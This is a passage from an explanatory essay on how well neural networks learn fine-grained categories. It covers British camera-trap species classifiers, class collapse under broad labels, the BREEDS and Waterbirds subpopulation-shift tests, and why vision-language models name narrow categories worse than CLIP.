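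### Squirrels and deer in Britain

Wildlife monitoring is one practical use of these abilities. Camera traps photograph passing animals automatically, and in Britain it can matter whether a photo shows a red or a grey squirrel. The law protects the native red squirrel but treats the grey as an invasive species. Researchers are developing feeders that give greys contraceptive bait, and these feeders must keep reds out where both species live.

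DeepFaune, a classifier from a French consortium, labels both species "squirrel". In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) retrained it on 28 British classes and tested it on 20,212 photographs that volunteers had collected with other cameras. The retrained model named the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, in 90.6% of them.

Fergus also calculated an F1 score for each species. This combines precision, the share of the network's "badger" labels that are right, with recall, the share of badger photographs that it finds:

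F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score was 0.97 for badgers, 0.96 for grey squirrels and 0.94 for roe deer. Across the 12 species with more than three test photographs, it averaged 0.92. On photographs held back from the training collection, the average was 0.99, but that test was easier because the pictures were already cropped to the animals.

Most of this test involves animals that look quite different from one another, such as badgers and rabbits, so the overall score is weak evidence about close categories. The squirrel results are more relevant. The network classified only 8 of 2,742 grey squirrel photographs as red. But the test included just three photographs of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and the network classified all three as grey, so the test gives almost no evidence of how often a feeder using this network would let red squirrels in.

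Rare species are difficult even for a fairly accurate network, because a small error rate on a much more common species can produce more false reports of the rare one than there are real examples. The test contained three photographs of muntjac, a small deer, and the network missed them all. It also labelled 242 photographs of other things as muntjac. Of these, 203 were of roe deer, under 4% of the roe deer photographs. Even if the network had found all three muntjac, only about 1% of its muntjac reports would have been right.

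Training on a tenth of the training set, about 150 pictures per class, gave about the same accuracy on the volunteers' photographs as training on the full set. Starting from a newer version of DeepFaune, built on DINOv3, raised accuracy by 1.8 points and cut the number of roe deer that the network misclassified as fallow deer from 407 to 126.

### New places and new cameras

A fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background, and a network can learn to associate that background with the animals that usually appear there. Tests on photographs from the same cameras then overstate how well the network recognises the animals themselves. Fergus cites an older study of Canadian parks in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. The study also found lower recall for rare species, with an average of 75% for classes with fewer than 500 training photographs,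 compared with 97% for those with more than 1,000.

Accuracy can fall much further when a network is tested on photographs from another continent. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that a version of CLIP adapted to African camera-trap photographs was right 84.77% of the time on African data but only 16.17% on American data. Both the backgrounds and the species differ between the two continents, so this drop is not a clean measure of how well the network tells close species apart.

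Large biological models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2 on 546 camera traps and had it choose only among species known to occur at each one. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 traps but between 50% and 80% at another 162.

The obvious remedy, retraining the model on earlier photographs from the same camera, can make the model worse. At 20 sites, simple retraining lowered average accuracy on later photographs from 75.8% to 53.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to having very few training photographs of some species and to changes in both the animals and the backgrounds from one period to the next. Accuracy rose to 82.2% when they adjusted only a small part of the model and gave rare species more weight in the loss, so much of the failure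 was due to their initial retraining method.

These losses also occur outside close categories. The other half of Shankar and colleagues' test came from ImageNetV2, a set of newer photographs collected in almost the same way as ImageNet's. All five people scored within one point of their ImageNet results, but the best network's score fell by 5.9 points. It fell by the same amount when the researchers left out the dogs and when they counted only objects. Networks seem to be generally weak at coping with small changes in the photographs.

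Networks can therefore separate hundreds or thousands of close categories when they have labels for each category, enough examples and familiar conditions. On dog breeds, a network from 2020 did better than people who had practised for two months. The evidence supports narrower limits much better than it supports a general inability to learn fine distinctions. Networks often need more examples of rare categories than anyone has collected, perhaps because they have to memorise them, and their accuracy can fall sharply in places they were not trained on.

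## What do networks learn about subcategories from broad labels alone?

The networks that distinguished between terrier breeds and between warbler species had trained on labels for every breed or species. A network trained only on the labels "dog" and "cat" may still encode the difference between poodles and terriers, because features that help it recognise dogs, such as ear shape, can also vary between breeds.

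### Looking for subclasses that the labels never named

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros merged ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 127 broader ones and trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the broad labels. They then took photographs from the narrow categories they had merged, found the photograph with the most similar representation for each one, and checked whether it came from the same narrow category. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 labels.

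This average mixes easy comparisons with hard ones. To match one macaque with another, the network has to distinguish macaques from both tractors and baboons, and training on broad labels already teaches the network to separate monkeys from tractors.

In *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) measured the two kinds of error separately. One of their datasets has 17 broad classes of living things with four subclasses each. After training a network, they fitted a linear probe using one labelled photograph of each subclass. The table shows the percentage of new photographs that the probe classified correctly.

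| Training | Broad class (17 options) | Subclass within one broad class (4 options) | Subclass (68 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.9 | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| Broad labels | 81.4 | 37.0 | 33.8 |
| Broad labels, with extra layers removed before testing | 50.8 | 46.6 | 37.4 |
| No labels | 27.4 | 47.7 | 18.6 |
| Bukchin and colleagues' method | 84.3 | 48.8 | 45.1 |

The network trained on broad labels did better than chance at choosing among four close subclasses, so it had kept some information about them. But it did worse than a network trained on the same photographs without labels. Broad labels therefore seem to make close subclasses harder to tell apart. The researchers removed the last layers of the second network in the table before testing it, and it did almost as well as the network trained without labels, so much of the damage was in those layers.

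Most of this loss does not show up in easier tests. When the researchers picked five of the 68 subclasses at random, the network trained on broad labels scored 85.1% and the one trained on narrow labels scored 91.1%. But five random subclasses all come from different broad classes about 61% of the time, so this test mostly measures broad distinctions. With all 68 options, the network trained on broad labels scored 33.8% and the one trained on narrow labels scored 59.0%. The loss also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 classes, broad labels gave 27.4% and narrow labels 28.8%.

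### Class collapse

Broad labels can have this effect because of how the network computes its scores. Its score for "dog" is W·q, where q is the representation of the photograph and W is a set of weights for the dog class. If all representations have the same length, the score is highest when q points in the same direction as W. Since W is the same for every dog, training pushes the representations of poodles and terriers towards the same point. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so this continues even after the network classifies every training photograph correctly.

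Researchers call the result class collapse, or neural collapse. They measure it by comparing the spread within classes to the spread between them:

NC₁ = (1/C) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of representations around their class average, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, used here in place of division. If collapse is complete, NC₁ is zero and a linear probe could recover nothing about breeds from the representations of the training photographs.

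Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that real networks can stop short of this. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the five labels until its representations had collapsed into five tight clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. An algorithm split each cluster in two without seeing the original labels, and a linear probe trained on the resulting groups identified the original class of new photographs 93% of the time, about as often as the same network does after training on all ten labels.

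Subclasses can remain distinguishable after collapse because NC₁ measures the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. If airplanes and dogs share a label and are a hundred times closer to each other than to any other class, NC₁ is tiny. A linear probe can still separate them by giving that small difference a large weight, as long as the airplanes all fall on one side of a boundary and the dogs on the other.

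This seems to conflict with the equations of Saxe and colleagues, in which a network never learns a distinction that its training targets leave out. But those equations assume that the inputs for different items are unrelated. Photographs of dogs already resemble one another more than they resemble photographs of airplanes, and the network's representation preserves some of that resemblance.

After 1,000 passes through the training data, the structure was still there in two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in an older one, VGG.

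How well the subclasses separated also depended on how similar they were. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, the network mixed up bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, although it kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses and trains. When they grouped the same 100 classes into random superclasses instead, the subclasses separated much better. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence about breeds of dog, which are much more alike than airplanes and dogs.

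Bukchin and colleagues' own method tries to prevent the collapse. It adds a second loss that pushes photographs of the same broad class apart, while keeping two altered copies of one photograph together. On its own, this loss would fight the cross-entropy loss, which pulls the same photographs together. So the method applies the second loss only to the direction in which each photograph lies from the class weights:

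direction = (q − w) / ‖q − w‖

where q and w are the representation and the class weights, both scaled to length one. The network can now pull every dog close to w and still arrange the breeds around it, with poodles on one side and terriers on another. Without this step, accuracy on the 68 subclasses was 36.1%. With it, accuracy was 45.1%, which recovers a bit less than half of the gap between broad and narrow labels.

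### Common features and rare ones

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why subclass features stay weak under broad labels. It models an image as a set of patches, where some show a feature shared by the whole superclass, about as many show a feature of one subclass, and the rest are noise.

Suppose a superclass has k equally common subclasses. Every image in the superclass contains the shared feature, but only one in k contains the feature of any particular subclass. With broad labels, the parts of the network that detect the shared feature therefore grow about k times as fast as those that detect a subclass feature. Once the shared-feature detectors are strong enough to classify the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero and the network learns little more. The subclass detectors end up about 1/k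 as strong, or about 1% with 100 breeds.

Narrow labels remove the imbalance. The poodle feature is as common as the dog feature among images labelled "poodle", so the network learns both at a similar rate.

This probably explains why the two classes in each of Yang and colleagues' odd pairs stayed so distinct. Airplanes and dogs have no obvious feature in common, so the network has to learn each separately, whereas it can recognise bicycles and motorcycles together by their two wheels and handlebars.

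The theory also predicts that narrow labels help with broad decisions on unusual images. For example, a close-up of a cat's fur doesn't show the ears, which may be the feature that identifies most cats. Hong and colleagues prove that a network trained on broad labels still misclassifies a substantial share of such images, even after training for as long as is practical. A network trained on narrow labels misclassifies very few, because it can use the subclass feature instead. The proof exaggerates the effect because it assumes a two-layer network, features that do not overlap, and training images that all contain the common feature.

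### Do narrow labels improve broad decisions?

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* cites a classifier for photographs of skin lesions, where training on specific diseases was crucial for matching dermatologists at the broader task of telling benign lesions from malignant ones.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea on iNaturalist by training networks on labels from different levels of its biological hierarchy, then training them further to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. Errors fell as the number of classes in the first stage increased to about 1,000, but rose again when the labels were much narrower. Giving every photograph its own label produced very high error, probably because the network could learn only accidental details. Random labels also did worse than any sensible way of dividing the groups. Extra labels seem to help only when they follow differences that matter for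 the broad task and leave enough photographs in each class.

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* looks more closely at when narrow labels help. Its basic experiment compares two small networks trained on the same photographs, one with broad labels and one with narrow labels. The second network's probability for each broad class is the sum of its probabilities for the subclasses.

In one task using CIFAR-10 images, a network must separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks. It needs only the boundary between animals and vehicles. Narrow labels also make it learn to tell cats from dogs, which is difficult and doesn't help with the task. The paper calls this high boundary redundancy. In this grouping, narrow labels never gave better results than broad ones.

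If the task is instead to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the broad task requires the difficult boundaries between cats and dogs and between cars and trucks. The extra boundaries that narrow labels add, such as cat versus truck, are easy to learn. Redundancy is low in this grouping, and narrow labels gave consistently better results. In a third grouping, with intermediate redundancy, narrow labels helped only when there were few training photographs.

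Boundary redundancy is hard to measure in photographs, so the paper also uses an artificial dataset of points on concentric circles. The broad label alternates from one circle to the next. If each circle is its own subclass, the narrow task needs the same boundaries as the broad one, and redundancy is zero. Mixing two or more subclasses on the same circle adds boundaries that the broad task doesn't need. The paper defines redundancy here as the fraction of each circle's points that don't belong to its main subclass. With zero redundancy, narrow labels never did worse than broad ones, and they did better when data were scarce. As redundancy rose, the advantage shrank and disappeared at smaller dataset sizes.

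The amount of data matters because of the way the loss splits into a broad part and a within-class part. When a network has many parameters and few photographs, many different solutions fit the training data. The within-class part then favours solutions that also separate the subclasses, and these tend to generalise better. When a small network has plenty of photographs, the broad task alone already narrows down the solutions, and the within-class part competes with it. In an experiment with handwritten Japanese characters, the network trained on narrow labels began to make more mistakes on the broad task even on its own training images. The paper proposes a compromise for future tests:

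loss = broad part + β × within-class part

Setting β to 0 gives training on broad labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary training on narrow labels.

These rules come from small networks and may not extend to large ones. In the larger networks the paper tested, low redundancy still favoured narrow labels, but the effect of the parameter-to-data ratio reversed for AlexNet, which had far more parameters than training photographs. Hong and colleagues also found a benefit for natural groupings of living things, where one might expect high redundancy. Perhaps the members of their 11 groups vary so much that no single feature identifies each group, but nobody has a general measure of redundancy that could settle this.

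### Do networks judge similarity as people do?

A network can answer "animal" or "vehicle" correctly by adding up the probabilities of narrower classes, even if its representation has no clear animal region. Huh and colleagues found signs of this in a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet labels. When it got a mammal or a bird wrong, it tended to pick another mammal or bird. Its mistakes on tools and home appliances did not stay within the category, probably because those objects look so different from one another.

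*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 473 people who were shown sets of three images and asked to pick the odd one out. A network's pick was the image left after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Random guessing would match the most common human answer a third of the time.

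When the three images came from broadly different categories, the networks matched it between 36% and 57% of the time, compared with 62% for individual people. A standard ImageNet classifier scored lowest. For images within one category, most networks scored between 46% and 58%, compared with 66% for people. Networks did much better when two images came from one category and the third from another. Classifiers and networks trained to match images with text then scored between 82% and 94%, compared with 89% for people.

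The networks were weak at the broad level, and most were weak at the narrow level too. They were strong at distinguishing ordinary categories, which their training labels or captions tend to mark. One classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of shared colours, textures or backgrounds. These results measure similarity, though, and a linear probe might still separate lizards from plants very accurately.

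The weakness was also fairly easy to reduce. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one network's representations to fit human judgements, used it to label many new image triplets, and trained other networks to reproduce its answers. Agreement on the broad triplets rose to between 66% and 69%. People score lower because individuals often disagree with the majority. The networks generally did not get worse at narrow distinctions. Given one labelled example per class, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets, some of which covered species of birds and flowers.

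Broad labels can produce a similar improvement without human similarity judgements. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into a few large classes. They found the directions along which CLIP's representations of the photographs varied most and split the photographs at the median of each, so three splits give 2³ = 8 classes. They trained networks from scratch on these labels and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes.

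To compare a network with a brain, they calculated how differently each responds to every pair of images:

difference between images i and j = 1 − correlation(response to i, response to j)

They then checked whether the pairs ranked in a similar order in the network and the brain. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the brain data as well as or better than those trained on 1,000, in both brain scans of eight people and recordings from two macaques. The comparison covered the higher visual areas because training made little difference to the match with early ones.

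The advantage was larger when the networks were compared with human judgements of similarity, taken from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices involving 1,854 kinds of object. The network trained on eight classes agreed with people more closely than any other model in the comparison did, including CLIP itself, and it was closer than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the objects. Networks trained on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs also agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

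The choice of broad classes matters a lot. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values, which mostly reflect properties like brightness, matched the brain worse than an untrained network did. The eight successful classes also drew on what CLIP had already learned from much more detailed training. To check how much this mattered, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these classes matched 1,000-class training on the human brain data and beat it on similarity judgements, but did slightly worse than training on the classes from CLIP.

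A high score on these comparisons doesn't mean that a network can tell close subclasses apart. Of the 1.7 million pairs among the 1,854 objects, only about 1% pair one living thing with another, so the ranking depends mostly on broad differences. A network could confuse macaques with baboons and still score almost as well. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising narrow categories takes more than a handful of broad distinctions, and suggest training networks on broad classes first and then on narrower ones.

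## Do networks recognise a category when its members are of kinds they have not seen?

Santurkar and colleagues built BREEDS, the tests behind the Dalmatian example, from ImageNet photographs. Each photograph already had a narrow label, so they could train a network on broad labels alone and still control which subclasses it saw.

### How BREEDS works

Santurkar and colleagues first had to repair WordNet. It has odd groupings and uneven depths, and it lets an entry have several parents, so one photograph could belong to two classes. In an automatic grouping by Huh and colleagues, for example, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet categories. Santurkar and colleagues deleted entries that convey nothing about appearance, removed redundant levels, inserted dummy levels to push some entries deeper, and assigned new parents to entries that had lost theirs. They also dropped ImageNet categories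 that did not fit anywhere in the hierarchy, and each remaining entry has only one parent.

Each of the four tasks uses superclasses from one depth of the class hierarchy. For every superclass, the researchers picked a fixed number of subclasses at random, then randomly put half in the training data and half in the test data. In the Living-17 task, a network learns "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and is tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. In Non-living-26, it learns "car" from racing cars and Model Ts and is tested on police vans and ambulances.

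Some of the random splits look unfair. In Entity-30, the network learns "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the test includes acorns and corn. To check that the tasks were possible, the researchers gave them to paid annotators. Each annotator saw 20 training photographs from each of two unnamed superclasses, then sorted 12 new photographs between them. The annotators did nearly as well on new subclasses as on familiar ones. For Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the margin of error.

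The networks lost far more. This table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, after training from scratch on each task. The last column gives its accuracy on the new subclasses after the researchers retrained its final layer on labelled photographs of them.

| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Familiar subclasses | New subclasses | New, final layer retrained |
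|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

For most of the networks tested, accuracy fell by more than 30% on new subclasses. It was still well above chance, which is about 6% on Living-17, so the networks had learned something that carries over to subclasses they had not seen. Networks that were more accurate on familiar subclasses also tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy on new ones.

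To compare networks with people, the researchers had their best network, DenseNet-121, choose between two superclasses at a time, as the annotators had. It clearly beat the annotators on familiar subclasses but did worse than them on new ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because an annotator can notice that one group is all dogs even when the group names are hidden, and most adults have seen many more kinds of dog than the two in the training data.

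### What retraining the final layer recovers

Retraining only the final layer leaves the network's representation unchanged. On Living-17, this recovered about 28 of the 34 points ResNet-50 had lost, so the representation already held most of the information needed to classify a papillon as a dog. The original final layer, fitted to bloodhounds and Pekinese, did not use that information properly.

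Accuracy fell further when the researchers chose splits in which the new subclasses were only distantly related to the familiar ones. But after retraining, accuracy was about the same for every split, which also suggests that the decision rule is the main problem.

However, the retraining used labelled photographs of the new subclasses, so it does not show that anyone could have found the better rule from the old subclasses, or that the representation contains a feature common to all dogs. A weighted sum can count a papillon's ears and a Great Pyrenees's white coat as separate signs of "dog". Networks trained entirely on the new subclasses did better than those with only a retrained final layer, so the representation also limited performance.

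Standard ways of making networks more robust helped very little. Blanking out random blocks of the training images raised the accuracy of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on Living-17's new subclasses from 58.2% to 59.6%, a gain within the margin of error. Training on images with altered textures, which is meant to make networks rely on shape, lowered accuracy to 44.0%. Texture therefore seems useful for recognising new kinds of animal.

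Mukherjee and colleagues tried teaching a network the hierarchy directly. The network predicts a very broad class partway through its layers and a narrower one later, and the later layers train only on photographs whose broad class it predicted correctly. This raised accuracy on new subclasses by at most 3% and brought the network's mistakes up to 11% closer to the right answer in the hierarchy.

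*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports a more promising approach, the generative classifier, which models what the photographs in each class look like and then picks the class that best accounts for a new photograph. When generative and standard classifiers were equally accurate on familiar subclasses, the generative ones did better on new subclasses, especially in Entity-30.

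### More kinds in training

Newer network designs have not closed the gap by themselves. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained five designs from scratch. On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% on subtypes it had seen to 56.8% on unseen ones, and the newer ConvNeXt-T's fell from 89.4% to 57.3%. Across their tests on BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and a larger ImageNet task, accuracy dropped by 29 to 40 percentage points.

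On iNaturalist, accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points. The superclasses were 25 biological orders, and the researchers trained on 3,427 species and held out another 3,427. That is an average of 137 training species per order, compared with two subclasses per superclass in Living-17, so a new species is much more likely to have a close relative in the training data. The datasets differ in other ways too, but networks seem to recognise new kinds within a broad class much more easily when they have trained on many kinds.

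Su and colleagues also found that networks' confidence falls only slightly on unfamiliar kinds, even though their accuracy drops. ResNet-50 got 43% of the new Living-17 photographs wrong, yet the average probability it gave its chosen answer fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. Blurring or otherwise degrading familiar photographs until accuracy dropped by the same amount lowered this confidence about twice as much. The network apparently treats a papillon as an ordinary member of some class, even when it picks the wrong one.

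The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was worst for superclasses with few subclasses in training. When the researchers increased the number of subclasses from one to four while keeping the number of photographs per superclass fixed, the extra mismatch on new subclasses fell from 31 points to 23.

### Familiar kinds in new proportions

Subpopulation shift can also involve only groups the network has seen. In Waterbirds, the standard test of this kind, researchers pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water, and a network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 4,795 training photographs. The largest group, landbirds on land, has 3,498, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56. A network that got all 56 wrong would lose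 only 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy.

In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), for example, a simple classifier using the representations of a small network pretrained on ImageNet correctly classified 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

Yang and colleagues split the probability of a label into three factors, which help explain this. For Waterbirds they are:

p(label, given photograph) = [p(bird, given label) / p(bird)] × [p(background, given label and bird) / p] × p(label)

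Here "bird" means the visible features of the bird itself. Dividing the formula for "landbird" by the formula for "waterbird" gives the odds of "landbird" against "waterbird". If the background depends only on whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird, a land background multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The network should then answer "waterbird" only if the bird's features outweigh this factor. This reasoning is correct for the training data but fails in a test where the background is unrelated to the bird.

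*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that standard training's score on the worst group fell from 64.9% when 95% of the backgrounds matched to 46.4% when all of them did, which left no counterexamples.

### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss, so large groups count most. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

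minimise over networks f: the maximum over groups g of L(f, g)

where L(f, g) is the average loss of network f on group g. This also gives the best protection against any change in proportions, because the worst possible mixture of groups is one that consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

Suppose 99% of the photographs are in a common group and 1% in a rare one. One network has a loss of 0.1 on the common group and 2.0 on the rare one, and another has losses of 0.2 and 0.4. Standard training minimises the average loss, which is about 0.12 for the first network and 0.20 for the second, so the first is better by that measure. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group, so the second is better under group DRO, with a worst loss of 0.4 rather than 2.0.

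A simpler method is to train the network as usual, freeze it, and retrain only the final layer on a small set of photographs in which every group is equally common. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) compares published results for the worst group in Waterbirds. Standard training scored 77.9%, group DRO 91.4% and last-layer retraining 92.9%. As in BREEDS, the representation already contained much of the needed information. The network had learned what waterbirds look like but gave the background too much weight.

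Group DRO needs group labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld them, it could only balance waterbirds against landbirds, and it scored 73.1% on the worst group, compared with 69.1% for standard training. Group labels can also be too broad. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the smallest Waterbirds group, and most methods did notably worse on it.

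### Hidden subclasses in medical images

In medicine, people may not know which groups within a category matter. If a chest X-ray is labelled only "abnormal", the label covers many diseases, and a network can have high overall accuracy while missing a rare one. Researchers call this hidden stratification. A network may also rely on features unrelated to the disease. In earlier work cited by To and colleagues, networks recognised pneumonia partly from hospital-specific markers on the scans, and then struggled with scans that lacked them.

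Yang and colleagues tested networks on several collections of chest X-rays. One of these, CheXpert, has 167,093 training images, of which only 506 come from the smallest group of patients. A network trained in the standard way scored 41.7% on its worst group. Group DRO raised this to 74.7%, and showing the network equal numbers of each class raised it to 74.3%. Neither method was given the patient groups, so much of the original failure probably came from one diagnosis being far more common than the other.

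Another collection combines X-rays from several sites. There, standard training scored 50.1% on the worst group and the best method only 61.8%.

Yang and colleagues found that networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their weakest class. In diagnosis, such a network could find more sick patients in a neglected group but also raise more false alarms.

### Rebalancing cannot supply missing kinds

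*Change is Hard* compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained networks. Rebalancing the data used to train the final layer improved worst-group accuracy by about 8% when the problem was a misleading cue such as the background, and by about 12% when some classes were rare. It made no difference when some kinds of input were rare within classes, although rebalancing the data used to train the whole representation helped slightly.

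Neither form of rebalancing helped with kinds that were absent from training, since there were no examples to give more weight. On Living-17, standard training scored 27.7% on the worst superclass, and the best method scored 33.1%.

A method by To and colleagues made more progress. It replaces a network's final layer with 15 reference points for each class and classifies a photograph by its distance from them. A penalty keeps the points for one class from becoming too similar, so the network can recognise dogs, for example, in several different ways. Accuracy on the worst Living-17 superclass rose from 53.3% to 63.0% without subclass labels.

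To and colleagues report a much higher baseline than Yang and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable. To and colleagues also started from a pretrained ResNet-50. Such networks are usually pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the "new" subclasses in BREEDS, so their network may have had an advantage.

### Large pretrained networks

Large-scale pretraining has removed most of the gap on Waterbirds. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tested DINOv2, which preceded DINOv3 and was also trained without labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They used OpenCLIP "zero-shot", meaning that it had no training on Waterbirds and chose between the two kinds of bird by matching each photograph to a short description.

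| Network and method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 21 million parameters, linear probe | 88.7 | 72.7 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters, linear probe | 97.8 | 92.8 |
| The same, last layer retrained with balanced groups | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot, photograph cropped to the main object | 80.3 | 64.5 |

Without group labels, the larger DINOv2 network beat the older ResNet-50 trained with group DRO. Its average accuracy was only five points above its worst-group accuracy, while the gap for standard training in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* was about 26 points. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that removes background information from CLIP's representations. The method was almost equally robust whether 95% or 100% of the training backgrounds matched the birds.

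Large-scale pretraining isn't enough by itself, as OpenCLIP's score of 46.9% shows. Scores also depend heavily on details of the test. In *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), the average accuracy of SigLIP, another image-text network, was 94.2% on one version of Waterbirds and 78.0% on another, with the same 80 prompt wordings.

Further training can also undo the benefits of pretraining. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that a network pretrained on about two billion web images recognised 55.4% of sketches of ImageNet categories, but only 12.2% after further training on the small ImageNetV2 collection.

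There is much less evidence about how large pretrained networks handle unseen subclasses. Su and colleagues describe this behaviour as untested. For networks trained from scratch, the drop on Living-17 has hardly changed, with ResNet-50 losing 34 points in 2020 and 32 in 2026.

### Were the new kinds really new?

Even a high BREEDS score would be hard to interpret if the network had been trained on billions of web images. The web contains many photographs of papillons, often with the word "papillon" beside them. A network could already have learned to associate papillons with dogs, so classifying them correctly would not show that it can extend the category to unfamiliar breeds.

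*CHiLS* (2023) provides some evidence that networks can work this way. The method has CLIP choose among the names of subclasses, then looks up which broad class the chosen subclass belongs to. This was more accurate than using the broad names on every dataset that came with a list of subclasses. CLIP had evidently learned a good deal about the narrow categories that helped it identify the broad ones.

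Su and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids most of this problem. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories and tested it on 3,872 subclasses that appear only in the larger version of ImageNet. The network trained from scratch had lost about 30 points on these subclasses, and the pretrained network lost about as much. Pretraining did make the network somewhat less overconfident and the new subclasses easier to detect as unusual.

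This supports the objection that pretraining helps mainly by leaving fewer things that are new to the network. But 1,000 categories are a tiny sample of what a web-scale network is trained on, and the iNaturalist results suggest that variety itself improves generalisation to new kinds. A better test would be to remove every photograph of certain subclasses from a web-scale collection, train a large network on the rest, and test it on the missing subclasses.

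The objection matters less for Waterbirds, where every species may be familiar and the difficulty is ignoring the background. A linear probe on *DINOv3* can already name most iNaturalist species, so recognising the birds is probably not the main problem for the largest networks. The objection also matters less to someone who only wants a working classifier, since a network that has seen every common breed will rarely be shown a new one. It matters a great deal for newly discovered species, new products and rare diseases.

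### From unfamiliar breeds to narrow distinctions

BREEDS measures a failure of coarse generalisation. A network that calls a papillon a fox has put it in the wrong superclass, but it might still tell bloodhounds from Pekinese perfectly. This evidence therefore supports the claim that narrow distinctions are an obstacle to general intelligence only if we add a further premise. One possible premise is that networks learn a broad category largely as a collection of the kinds they have seen, and so need examples of most kinds to recognise it reliably. Rare kinds would then limit a network's broad knowledge as well as its narrow knowledge. The large drops in accuracy with two subclasses per superclass fit this premise. The much smaller drops with more than a hundred also fit it, but they suggest that a network needs to see only enough kinds for a new one to resemble something familiar, rather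 than every kind.

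## Why do vision-language models lag at naming narrow categories?

Large pretrained networks such as CLIP were trained on photographs of most kinds of dog and bird, so unfamiliar kinds are less of a problem. But vision-language models (VLMs) built on these networks often fail to name kinds that the underlying network can tell apart. Ghosh and colleagues tested Molmo, an open VLM that uses CLIP to process images, on photographs of flowers, pets, food and ImageNet objects, with five possible names for each. Molmo picked the right name 68.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for CLIP on its own.

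### How a VLM is put together

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch. A connector, often a two-layer network, converts these vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors and the text of the question as input and produces an answer word by word.

Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that already work separately, and join them in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the VLM learns to produce captions for photographs. Often only the connector changes at this stage, while the other two parts stay frozen. In the second, called instruction tuning, the VLM learns from sample questions and answers. The usual loss is cross-entropy, added up over the words of the caption or answer:

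loss = − sum over words of log p(word, given the photograph and the earlier words)

Captions like "a dog on a lawn" act as broad labels. If that is the caption for a photograph of a Keeshond, a breed of dog, this loss trains the model to associate the photograph with the word "dog" but teaches it nothing about the word "Keeshond".

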